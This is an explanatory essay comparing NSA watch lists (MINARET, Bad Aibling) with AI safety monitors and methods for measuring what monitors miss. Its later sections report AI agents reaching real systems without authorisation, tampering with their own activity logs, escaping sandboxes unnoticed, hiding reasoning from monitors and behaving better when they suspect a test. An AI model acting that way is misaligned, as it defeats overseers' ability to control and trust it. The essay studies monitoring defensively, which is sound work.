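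Reviewing entries as they expire takes staff time. If a list has 200,000 entries that each expire after a year, staff have to review 800 on each of 250 working days. At two minutes each, that would keep four or five people busy, and a three-month expiry date would need about 18. With that workload, people will probably renew everything without thinking. A company could save effort by giving short expiry dates only to rules it wrote for a temporary reason, such as a news event or a weakness in one version of a model. China's minimum size for weekly updated keyword libraries discourages removing old entries, since a provider near the minimum has to replace whatever it deletes.

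Developers can check whether a monitor still works by running it on a held-out test set, a collection of labelled examples they never use for training, but the set has to be large. With 100 harmful examples, a measured recall of 95 per cent has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so developers could easily miss a fall to 90. With 1,000 examples, the margin is a little over one point. Harmless examples are easier to collect, but the monitor must process about 30,000 of them without a false alarm before developers can be reasonably sure that its false-positive rate is below 0.01 per cent.

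Test sets go out of date as well. A monitor can keep a perfect score on chats from 2024 while it misses most harmful agent sessions. A company needs an old set that never changes and a new one that it refreshes from current traffic. If a probe's score falls on the old set, the underlying model has probably changed, and if it falls only on the new set, the change is probably in the traffic or in what the probe is meant to detect. The refreshed set costs more because people have to keep labelling it. Developers who repeatedly adjust a monitor to do well on either set gradually turn that set into training data.

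An AI developer knows the date of every update to its own model, so it can run these tests on its probes before release. NSA had no such notice when a target opened a new account. Duan recommends testing after any fine-tuning, and found that a prediction based on the old model could pick out the probes most likely to fail, so a company short of time can check those first. Changes in traffic, such as users switching from chats to agents, happen without notice, so to catch them the company needs regular tests and separate hit counts for each product.

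## When a filter's purpose widens

Drift makes a filter worse at its original job, but people can also find new uses for a filter that is still accurate. The best-documented case is a group of NSA watch lists that came to contain the names of about 1,650 Americans, including Martin Luther King.

### From Cuba to the peace movement

In the early 1960s, other agencies sent NSA the names of Americans for two main reasons, according to the Church Committee. The FBI wanted to follow trade and travel between the United States and Cuba, and the Secret Service wanted warning of threats to the President. In a May 1962 memo, the FBI promised NSA a list of people in whom it had "an investigative or an intelligence interest", which could have meant almost anyone. But agencies made requests only occasionally, and NSA had no regular programme for listing Americans. The Secret Service's interest grew after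 President Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. *The Time of Investigations*, a short official NSA history, dates the practice from then, though the committee found that it had started by 1962.

On 20 October 1967 the Army's intelligence chief, General William Yarborough, asked NSA for any sign that foreign governments were controlling or influencing American "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations. He named no groups and didn't mention targeting American citizens. The next day, NSA's director told the other intelligence agencies that NSA was putting extra effort into it. A senior NSA official later called the request "unprecedented". The United States Intelligence Board, which normally approved what NSA searched for, never approved a watch list on civil disturbances.

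The agencies then began to send names systematically. These are the totals up to 1973:

| Source of the names | Main interest | American names |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Protesters and "extremists" with possible foreign ties | about 950 |
| Secret Service | Threats to the President and other officials | about 180 |
| CIA | Alleged radicals | about 30 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Travellers to North Vietnam | 20 |
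| NSA | Names connected with existing entries | 50 to 75 |
| Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs | Drug trafficking | about 450 |

Without the drug list, the total was about 1,200. Foreign names always far outnumbered American ones. At the peak in early 1973, the lists held about 6,000 foreign names.

The Secret Service's entries show how a reasonable purpose can widen. Protecting the President came to include providing a "secure environment" for him, and a demonstration might make that environment less secure. So the Secret Service submitted the names of people and groups active in the civil rights and antiwar movements, although it didn't consider them a direct threat to anyone. Each step was fairly small, but together they took the Secret Service far beyond looking for assassins.

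The names NSA itself added to the list were usually connected to names already on it. Lew Allen, who became NSA's director in August 1973, agreed at a public hearing that NSA had generated no new names, only details such as aliases and addresses. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975), the published record of the hearing, NSA later corrected this, explaining that its staff had added names, usually an officer of a listed organisation or the organisation to which a listed person belonged.

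The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that campaigns to declassify documents, forced the release of some of the names after a seven-year effort. Besides King, they included the boxer Muhammad Ali, the newspaper humorist Art Buchwald, and Senators Frank Church and Howard Baker. Church later chaired the committee that investigated the lists, and Baker questioned Allen at the hearing. Most of those named had criticised the Vietnam War, but Baker supported it, and nobody has established why he was listed. NSA's own history of the period, quoted in Lawfare, gives a total of over 1,600, which fits the committee's figures.

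### MINARET and the telephone booths

On 1 July 1969 NSA gave the programme a charter and a codename, MINARET. The charter covered foreign attempts to influence American groups, and also Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", even if they had no foreign connection. It described hiding NSA's involvement as an "equally important aspect" of the project.

The new rules stopped agencies from submitting names by telephone alone, but they also made the results harder to trace. NSA now hand-delivered any message to, from or mentioning a listed American, with no serial number and no sign of where it came from. Before 1969, it had done this only with messages between two Americans. The Church Committee pointed out that the practice kept such messages out of any official study, so it would have been hard to use the files to find out whether the programme was worthwhile.

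Next, in April 1970, the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs asked NSA for any communications about illegal drug trafficking. The bureau believed dealers were arranging shipments from public telephones in New York, including a booth at Grand Central Station, but had decided it couldn't legally tap the phones. NSA instead monitored the international circuits that carried the calls. A tap would have covered a few booths, but these circuits carried calls from cities all over the country. By 1973 NSA had listened to 19 links between the United States and South America.

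At the station that did most of this work, operators sent fewer than 10 per cent of the intercepted calls to headquarters, and headquarters passed on fewer than 10 per cent of those. Fewer than 1 in 100 intercepted calls therefore reached the drug agents. The Intelligence Board approved drug trafficking as a subject in August 1971, 16 months after the request. International terrorism also became a subject that year.

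### What the lists produced

The lists led to about 3,900 reports, or nearly two a day over six years. Allen told the hearing that about 2,000 concerned drugs and 1,900 the other subjects. The committee's final report reverses these figures, giving 2,000 for the non-drug reports. The total may be too low. According to a footnote in the final report, NSA had destroyed the non-drug material from before the autumn of 1969, and the 2,000 covers only the later period, although another passage gives the same figure for all six years.

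The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for, or control over, domestic dissidents. Most of the messages were personal or concerned rallies that were already public knowledge. They included a magazine correspondent's report from Southeast Asia and a war supporter's invitation to speakers for a rally. An FBI official testified that the Bureau had got "very little in the way of good product" from the names it supplied.

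Allen was more positive, saying that NSA's work had prevented a major terrorist act in the United States and stopped some large drug shipments, and that the requesting agencies had expressed their appreciation. He added that those agencies and the Intelligence Board had approved the requirements, and that two attorneys general and a defence secretary had reviewed the activity. All the messages had at least one end abroad, and except for the South American telephone calls, NSA had already intercepted them for other reasons. NSA had also refused some names, including a large number submitted by the Justice Department that seemed too close to ordinary law enforcement.

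Parts of this defence are weaker than others. The board had approved work on drugs, terrorism and the President's safety, but it never discussed targeting Americans. NSA argued that board members had approved the practice by sending in the names, but that means the people making the requests were also approving them. Allen also withdrew one claimed success. A draft of his statement credited the watch list with exposing an assassination plot abroad, but when he checked, he couldn't confirm that NSA had selected the message because of the list.

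His most serious argument is that a terrorist act was prevented, and preventing a massacre could justify many useless reports. He would give details only in a closed session. But even if the claim is correct, it supports searching for terrorists and doesn't justify listing Art Buchwald. When a filter has several purposes and someone questions one of them, its defenders can point to the best results from another.

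Allen also told the Church Committee that NSA's messages did reveal foreign influence, though he understood that the CIA had judged the degree of foreign control to be very small. He acknowledged that NSA's view was biased because it saw only messages with a foreign end. Senator Walter Mondale described a message in which an American peace activist invited a singer abroad to support a concert in person or, failing that, with money. This invitation was a correct hit because the Defense Intelligence Agency had asked about foreign funding of antiwar groups.

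### How the watch lists ended

In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. The watch lists continued for another year. Justice Department officials learned of them during a criminal case in 1973, when prosecutors had to find out whether the government had intercepted the defendants' communications. The government had intercepted them, and it dropped the case to avoid explaining how.

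Allen suspended the reports soon after he took over in August, and in September he asked each agency head to confirm that the names were still appropriate. On 1 October Attorney General Elliot Richardson told NSA that he doubted the practice was legal. NSA then stopped accepting Americans' names. No court had ruled on the lists and no statute banned them, so the Church Committee warned that a president could order NSA to start again at any time.

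### American selectors at a German station

An agency can also run its filter for another country. From 2004 Germany's BND shared the results of satellite interception at Bad Aibling in Bavaria with NSA, which supplied about four-fifths of the selectors. Electrospaces' *Secret report reveals* (2016) cites press figures of roughly 690,000 telephone numbers and 7.8 million internet identifiers between 2002 and 2013. These totals overstate the number of people, because a computer may need up to about 20 spellings of a single e-mail address to find it in different kinds of traffic. The BND didn't know how many distinct addresses NSA's list contained.

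Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, examined the selectors that the BND had refused. In 2015 the Bundestag received an open version of his report, which describes how the checks worked. Until June 2008, staff at Bad Aibling searched by hand for the German dialling code and German company names. After that, a program did the work in three stages. It first rejected selectors with an obvious German marker, such as the code +49 or an address ending in ".de". It then compared the rest with a list of other identifiers that the BND knew belonged to people or firms protected by the German constitution. Finally, it looked for selectors that were against "German interests", which nobody had defined.

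By March 2015 the BND had a list of 39,082 rejected selectors. It had never used some of them, but others had been active for a while before anyone noticed. In late 2005 its staff found several dozen telephone numbers belonging to the aerospace companies EADS and Eurocopter, and they removed the numbers in January 2006. In August 2013, after press reports that NSA had spied on EU offices, an employee searched the active list for government addresses in EU countries. He found more than 10,000, covering about two-thirds of the member states, and the head of the station told him to remove them.

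The program had missed these because its main task was to protect Germans. A French ministry's address has no German marker, so only the last stage could have stopped it, and that stage depended on what individual employees thought German interests were. The program also rejected acceptable selectors. It refused some mobile phones' serial numbers because they began with 49, although those digits have nothing to do with Germany in a serial number. It refused others because American analysts had used the names of German cities as labels.

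It isn't clear that NSA's purpose at Bad Aibling widened. The numbers for EADS were there within two years of the station's handover, so NSA may have wanted European targets from the start. The case does show how little a host can learn about a requester's purpose from the selectors. According to Electrospaces, NSA at first didn't explain why it wanted its internet selectors, and in May 2015 the BND temporarily stopped using them for that reason. The BND wasn't innocent either, since it had also been using its own selectors connected with partner countries.

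### Why lists tend to grow

These cases suggest that a list will probably grow beyond its original purpose, even if everyone involved means well, when the machinery for searching already exists, adding a term is easy, the person who asks for the term isn't harmed by its mistakes, and secrecy prevents anyone else from correcting them.

Simple arithmetic illustrates the third premise. Suppose a new term brings its requester a benefit B and a burden C, and places a burden E on other people through wasted review, mistaken blocks and lost privacy. The term does more good than harm only if B is greater than C + E, but the requester will ask for it whenever B is greater than C. If B is 10, C is 1 and E is 30, the requester gains 9 while everyone combined, including the requester, loses 21. If the term is secret, the people who bear E can't object because they don't know about it.

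A filter's purpose is easier to widen when the collection system already exists, and the watch lists mostly fit this pattern. NSA was already intercepting nearly all the traffic. Allen offered this as a defence, but it also explains why adding a name took so little effort. The exception was the drug programme, for which NSA had to monitor new circuits, so a determined customer can also get collection expanded.

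AI monitors have been through several changes of scope since the middle of 2025:

| Date | Change | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic's revised usage policy adds detailed rules on cyberattacks and relaxes a broad ban on campaign content | New abilities of AI agents; users' complaints about the ban |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces plans to contact parents of suicidal under-18s, and the authorities if necessary | Concern about teenagers' safety |
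| March 2026 | Canada's AI minister asks OpenAI to re-examine a year of flagged messages | The Tumbler Ridge shootings |
| June 2026 | Anthropic adds a classifier against one way of finding software vulnerabilities | US export controls |
| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows its biology classifier | Frustrated researchers and other users |

Two of the five include a narrowing, which the simple argument doesn't predict. Applying each premise to an AI company makes the reasons clearer.

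A company's monitor can process every exchange, and the company can use it to look for something else without new collection equipment. For example, Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against copying the model. There may be safety reasons to prevent copying, but doing so also protects the company's business, and the same monitoring system serves both aims.

Adding a term takes little work. If a monitor works from a written policy, someone can add a new category by writing a paragraph. Even a trained classifier doesn't take long. Anthropic had its new one in service 18 days after the US government imposed export controls. But running a new category can be expensive, and the company will notice the expense very quickly if people have to review the false alarms.

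AI companies suffer from only some of their filters' mistakes. Blocking a legitimate request annoys a user who can go elsewhere, which is probably why Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier within about two months. NSA's customers had no such reason to shorten their lists. But an AI company has much less reason to narrow a filter that silently flags conversations for a reviewer, because users don't notice its mistakes.

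It doesn't restrain governments either. The American officials who wanted the new cybersecurity classifier didn't have to deal with its extra false alarms. The Canadian minister's request might save a life, but it involves a new use of messages that OpenAI had flagged to enforce its own rules, and the people who wrote those messages had no say in it.

Secrecy is weaker as well, because companies publish dated usage policies, and anyone can compare two versions. This is an advantage over MINARET, which the Justice Department's own lawyers discovered by accident. But a usage policy lists what people may not do, and a monitor's instructions may be broader or narrower. Transparency reports have a similar limit. OpenAI's count of its reports of child sexual abuse material shows the scale of one kind of monitoring, but it wouldn't show that the company had started to look for something else.

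The purpose of monitoring a model for misbehaviour can widen too. A company that records everything a coding agent does, to check that the agent isn't cheating, also records what the programmer asked for, how often, and how long the work took. An employer might find that information useful when deciding whom to promote, and could get it from the existing logs without adding a search term.

### When widening is justified

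Refusing every new purpose would be a poor rule. Early chatbots couldn't run commands on someone's server, so early policies had little reason to mention it. A company that never updated its first list of harms would miss the worst things its newer models can do. Senator Church told the hearing that nobody on the committee would quarrel with protecting the President or fighting the drug trade, but he objected to the lack of an adequate legal basis.

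OpenAI's plans for teenagers are a harder case. In August 2025 the company said it didn't refer cases of self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Three weeks later it announced the exception for under-18s, and a critic could say the promise had lasted less than a month. But the harm was serious, and the new rule covered a limited group for a stated reason. The company also announced the change before making it, so parents could read the rule and disagree with it.

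Openness alone doesn't make a new purpose a good one. China openly requires AI providers to keep lists of keywords for detecting subversion, but this is still a way to suppress political opinions. The watch lists had the same fault when they moved from people who might attack the President to people who might attend a demonstration. A filter for criticism of a war targets what people think, unlike a filter for instructions on making nerve agents, which are dangerous in themselves.

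It also matters whether a search under the new purpose could find nothing. Yarborough had asked whether foreign powers were controlling American protesters, and the answer could have been no. If NSA had looked for a year, found little and stopped, the episode would be easier to defend. Instead the question changed. The 1969 charter covered Americans who might cause disturbances, with or without foreign help. In 1970 J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, wrote that the material helped in "determining the extent of international cooperation among New Leftists". Left-wing activists do write to each other across borders, so a search for the extent of their cooperation will always find some.

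Another possible warning sign is a request made because a narrower method isn't legally available. The drug agents in the telephone booth case turned to NSA for this reason. A police force that has trouble getting a warrant for one person's conversations might similarly ask an AI company to add a category to its monitor. The company would then search everyone's conversations so that the police could avoid the legal safeguards on searching one person's.

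Most of these problems are easier to catch if someone other than the requester has to approve each new purpose and the approval expires on a set date. Allen introduced a similar check late in the programme, in September 1973, when he wrote to each agency head asking them to review the current list and confirm that its contents were appropriate, including under the agency's own legal powers. The FBI alone had more than 600 people and organisations on the lists at the time. Allen told the Church Committee that his request effectively ended the programme. The Attorney General's letter two weeks later must have contributed a lot, but it is still striking that after six years of adding names, no agency got the list of Americans renewed.

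## Measuring what a monitor misses

An agency deciding whether to renew a watch list could read the reports the list had produced, but not the useful messages it had missed. Anyone who runs a filter has this problem. Reviewing the hits is enough to measure precision, the share of hits that are correct. Recall, the share of useful messages that the filter catches, also depends on the misses, which are in the unflagged traffic.

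At the company with ten million conversations a day, the best monitor flags about 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that nine or ten of those are harmful. The monitor's recall was about 95 per cent if there were ten harmful conversations that day, but below 10 per cent if there were a hundred, and the reviewers would see the same hits in either case.

### Sampling the unflagged traffic

The company could check a random sample of the conversations that its monitor didn't flag. If a share p of them is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations include no harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the reviewers find none. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean sample a one-in-twenty event:

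(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Therefore, to show that fewer than one unflagged conversation in a million is harmful, reviewers have to check about three million and find no harmful ones.

The table assumes that the monitor catches 9.5 harmful conversations a day, and that 20 reviewers check 60 conversations each per working day.

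| Conversations checked, none harmful | Upper bound on harmful share | Most the monitor could be missing per day | Lowest recall this allows | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 49% | 10 years |
| 60 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.5 | 95% | 200 years |

So ten years of checking without finding anything would establish only that the monitor catches about half of the harmful conversations, or more.

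If the monitor produces scores, reviewers can look for misses with less work by sampling heavily from just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common. But this method doesn't find the harmful conversations that received very low scores.

A language model could do the checking instead. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, a sample of three million would give people only about 300 false alarms to read. But the model could also miss harmful conversations, so a clean result wouldn't prove that the sample contained none.

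A company can also estimate what a monitor misses by comparing it with a second one. Suppose that in a month monitor A catches 80 harmful conversations, monitor B catches 60, and 48 of these are the same. If the monitors make independent mistakes, A should catch about the same share of B's 60 as of all harmful conversations. A caught 48 of the 60, so its recall is about 80 per cent and the total is about 100. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The weak point is again the assumption of independence. If the monitors tend to miss the same conversations, they will also tend to catch the same ones, and the calculation will overestimate the recall of both.

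### How agencies judged their own filters

Intelligence agencies mostly defended their filters with success stories and counts of reports. A success story, such as the NSA director's claim about a prevented terrorist act, shows at most that recall was above zero. A count of reports shows how much an agency relies on a source, which partly depends on what other sources it has.

The most thorough public attempt to do better came from Britain. In 2016, while Parliament was debating a surveillance powers bill, the government asked David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, to examine the case for collecting data in bulk. In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) wrote that a few success stories were not enough, even if they withstood careful scrutiny. A full assessment also had to look at failures, estimate a power's overall contribution, and ask whether less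 intrusive methods would have worked.

The agencies could give him only some of this. GCHQ told him that just under half of its intelligence reports used data from bulk interception, and over half of those on terrorism. It also said that 95 per cent of the cyber-attacks on Britain the agencies detected in the first half of 2016 were discovered only through such data. This figure doesn't measure recall, because it is a share of the attacks detected rather than of all attacks. If the agencies detected 100 attacks, bulk interception alone revealed 95 of them, whether the real number was 110 or 10,000. The figure is good evidence that the other methods were finding very little on their own.

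Anderson found that the agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception achieved its aim. Managers told him that when a search didn't give analysts the answer, they kept searching until one did. He had the impression that they saw no need to assess the power's failure rate because its value seemed so obvious to them.

Official counts put errors at 57 in 2013 and 60 in 2014 for interception of all kinds. Most were mistakes such as intercepting the wrong address or collecting too much. The system recorded messages that an agency had wrongly taken, but had no equivalent record of messages it should have taken and didn't.

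### Two reviews with opposite results

In January 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviewed a programme in which the NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The Board found that the programme had shown "minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. Campaigners in Britain used this finding to argue against bulk powers in general, and Anderson's conclusions appear to flatly contradict it.

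| | US phone records | British bulk acquisition | British bulk interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agencies collected | Numbers, dates and durations of calls | Data about calls and other communications, but no content | Messages, and data about them |
| Reviewer | PCLOB, 2014 | Anderson, 2016 | Anderson, 2016 |
| Main evidence | Classified briefings and documents, and a few investigations in detail | 25 case studies from MI5, internal documents, interviews | 13 case studies from GCHQ, intelligence reports, internal documents, interviews |
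| Finding | Minimal value against terrorism | Proven operational case | Proven operational case |

PCLOB found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack. The records mostly duplicated what the FBI could find out for itself. Two Board members wrote dissenting statements, according to freegovinfo, a site for government documents librarians.

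Anderson had unusually good access. He and his security-cleared team examined about 60 case studies across four powers and questioned about 85 officials. They also asked for internal papers that were unhelpful to the agencies' case, and received them without redactions. Some of the cases are impressive. After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, GCHQ used data from bulk interception to locate the hostages within 72 hours. The content of messages then showed that the hostages' lives were in immediate danger, and soldiers rescued them. Anderson thought it highly likely that, without bulk interception, at least one hostage would have died before being rescued.

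Still, the agencies chose the cases, so they can show that a power sometimes works but can't be used to estimate how often. The internal papers partly remedy this, because staff wrote many of them for their own planning. These papers record some doubts, including that growing encryption threatened the value of interception.

The two reviewers also set different tests. PCLOB asked whether the phone records had changed the outcome of an investigation. Anderson asked whether a power had made a significant contribution at any stage, including early work such as identifying someone or ruling them out. He argued that it was too simple to require one source to be decisive, because successes usually come from many sources combined. That's reasonable, but almost any tool that analysts use every day will pass his test. MI5's managers told him that once they needed to act against a threat, they would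 always find the resources, and would use other means if they had no bulk data. They valued the data mainly for speed in the early stages.

Much of the contradiction disappears when the programmes are considered separately. Anderson accepted the finding about American phone records, but argued that British bulk acquisition covered more kinds of data and more purposes, and that analysts used it far more. NSA searched its phone records from about 300 starting numbers in 2012, while MI5 made 20,042 applications to use its data in 2015. Heavy use is weak evidence of value, though, as the FBI's experience with STELLARWIND suggests. The American programme most similar to British bulk interception was Section 702, which PCLOB found valuable in its other 2014 report. More than a quarter of NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from Section 702.

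Neither reviewer tested keyword selection. The American phone records contained no words to search, and Section 702 allowed selection only by identifier. GCHQ selected intercepted messages in two ways. It compared traffic with identifiers, or "strong selectors", and it ran complex queries that combined perhaps three or four criteria, which could include content, to reduce false positives. It used the complex queries, for example, to look for people who might be breaking UN sanctions.

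Content mattered in six of the 13 interception cases, but no case relied on content alone. In some of them, analysts read the messages only after other data had led them to a phone or an e-mail address. Two-thirds of GCHQ's most valuable reports from intercepted material were based on content. This shows that reading the right person's messages is useful, but not that searching for keywords is a good way to find that person.

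### Planting known cases

An agency could hardly have measured its recall even if it had wanted to. GCHQ's strong-selector process automatically discarded every message that didn't match, so staff couldn't go back and check the unflagged messages for ones it had missed. They could have sent a test telex to check that the computer matched a listed word, but they couldn't have got real plotters to write a few hundred messages to test it on.

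AI developers can plant, or "seed", known bad cases among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores monitors this way and defines the miss rate as the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor classifies as harmless, which is 100 per cent minus recall.

Suppose a company plants 200 transcripts in which a coding agent uses a password without permission, and the monitor flags 184. Its measured recall is 184 ÷ 200, or 92 per cent. The usual approximation for the 95 per cent confidence interval is

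0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200) = 0.92 ± 0.038

or about 88 to 96 per cent. (Wilson's method, which is more accurate near 100 per cent, gives 87 to 95.) With 200 planted cases, the company has learned more about the monitor's recall than it would from years of random checks.

It can then estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor is missing. If the monitor caught 40 real cases last month, the total was probably about 40 ÷ 0.92, or 43, so it missed three or four.

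That estimate is reliable only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. Suppose a third of the real misbehaviour is of a kind that nobody thought to plant, and the monitor catches only 20 per cent of it. Overall recall is then 68 per cent, and the monitor missed about 19 cases. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this problem, because it covers only sampling error. It is also too narrow if the 200 transcripts are 20 small variations on each of ten scenarios and the monitor tends to catch or miss all the variations of a scenario together. In that case, the effective sample size is closer to ten than 200.

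### Replaying old traffic

A developer that keeps its records can run a new monitor over old traffic. Anthropic did this in 2026 and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions said that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models a real internet connection.

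Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for such incidents. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and led to three incidents. It missed a fourth because that transcript was never scanned. The company had used an AI agent to find the tests that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a whole set of them. Recall figures usually leave out this kind of miss, just as they leave out the messages an agency misses by listening to the wrong cable.

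Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is an encouraging result from a small seeded test. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The company also knew about the four when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find. The result therefore makes a large number of other similar incidents unlikely, but doesn't rule out a few.

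### Comparing verdicts with actions

A coding agent leaves a log of its commands, so a developer can often find out what the agent did, such as whether it changed a test or used a password, without relying on the monitor. Logs help much less with misuse, because a company rarely learns what a user did after closing the chat.

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a neat version of the idea. (CoT, or "chain of thought", is another name for a model's written reasoning.) The researchers planted a cue in a question that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they knew that the cue had influenced it, whatever reasons it gave. They then calculated how often the model followed the cue and the monitor failed to flag it:

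escape rate = share of answers changed by the cue × (1 − share the monitor flags)

If the cue changes 30 per cent of answers and the monitor flags 80 per cent of those, the escape rate, meaning the share of all answers that are unnoticed failures, is 6 per cent. The paper treats a higher escape rate as a sign of a worse monitor, but that holds only if the cue changes the same share of answers in each comparison. For a model whose answers changed half as often, the escape rate would be 3 per cent with the same monitor.

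A developer that uses logs to check its monitor has to store them where the agent can't change them. OpenAI has reported that agents running on its GPT-6 Astra model tried to tamper with records of their own activity, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on monitoring research. The agents' reasoning still made their intentions clear, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that they had successfully altered the reasoning.

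### Letting outsiders test the monitor

Developers can also pay outsiders to look for misses, as Anthropic did with the volunteers who attacked its Constitutional Classifiers. They have different ideas about what might go wrong and less reason to hope that the monitor does well, but their access limits what they can find.

METR had limited access when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the company's internal report of August 2026. Anderson, by contrast, had been able to question staff and read internal papers at some of the most secretive organisations in Britain. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review or redact it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different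 terms in future.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has made a more ambitious proposal. In an "embedded evaluation", independent testers work inside an AI company and test specific claims about its safety measures. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) starts with three claims about monitoring: that monitors cover every internal use of the company's AI, that they would detect an agent operating without permission, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Testing coverage separately makes sense after Anthropic's fourth incident. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

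### What recent tests have found

Published tests of misbehaviour monitors mostly use seeded cases or artificial environments. Monitors fairly consistently do better when they can use a model's reasoning, as in OpenAI's study of cheating on programming tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) extended the comparison to 13 evaluations in 24 environments and again found reasoning far more useful than outputs alone.

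The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that letting a weak monitor think for longer helped it monitor a stronger agent, and that the extra thinking helped more when the monitor could see the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. A company could also replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be equally capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

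A model's reasoning is still an incomplete record. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring it but states that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

A measured miss rate can also depend heavily on the test cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a retired monitor based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 30 tasks in which an agent had secret instructions to do something harmful as well as its normal work. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that the monitor missed between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent of the successful harmful actions in the standard version. When the researchers prepared the harmful cases more carefully, the same monitor, still with access to both the agent's actions and its reasoning, missed 23 per cent. A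 company that had run only the standard version could honestly have published a recall above 99 per cent.

The models are also changing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. They conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

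One of those properties is a model's need to write down its working. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning can't catch a plan that the model works out without writing it down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning, though they had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had explicitly told them to do this, so the result doesn't show whether they would do it unprompted.

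In another experiment, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor had access only to their actions. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45 per cent of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert. The figure was below 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for DERWENT, AISI's name for the newest model it had tested.

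The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of rounds in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so about 16 per cent of all rounds ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. The figure isn't the monitor's miss rate, because a failed attempt doesn't count as an escape even if the monitor overlooks it. A model that was better at escaping would raise the figure even if the monitor's recall stayed the same. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

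Even so, a threefold rise is worrying. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

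### When the model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a telex stayed the same when GCHQ tested its computers. Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

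Anthropic has examined models' internal activations to try to measure how often they act on the suspicion that they are being tested, rather than just consider it. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the company found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32 and 36 per cent. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives these figures and objects that the company hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because if suspicion makes a model behave better, a safety test overstates its safety by an unknown amount.

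A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one rather artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative. But if the 7 per cent had come from a company's safety test, and the model cheated in real use as often as it did without the sentence, the test would have understated the cheating rate almost fivefold.

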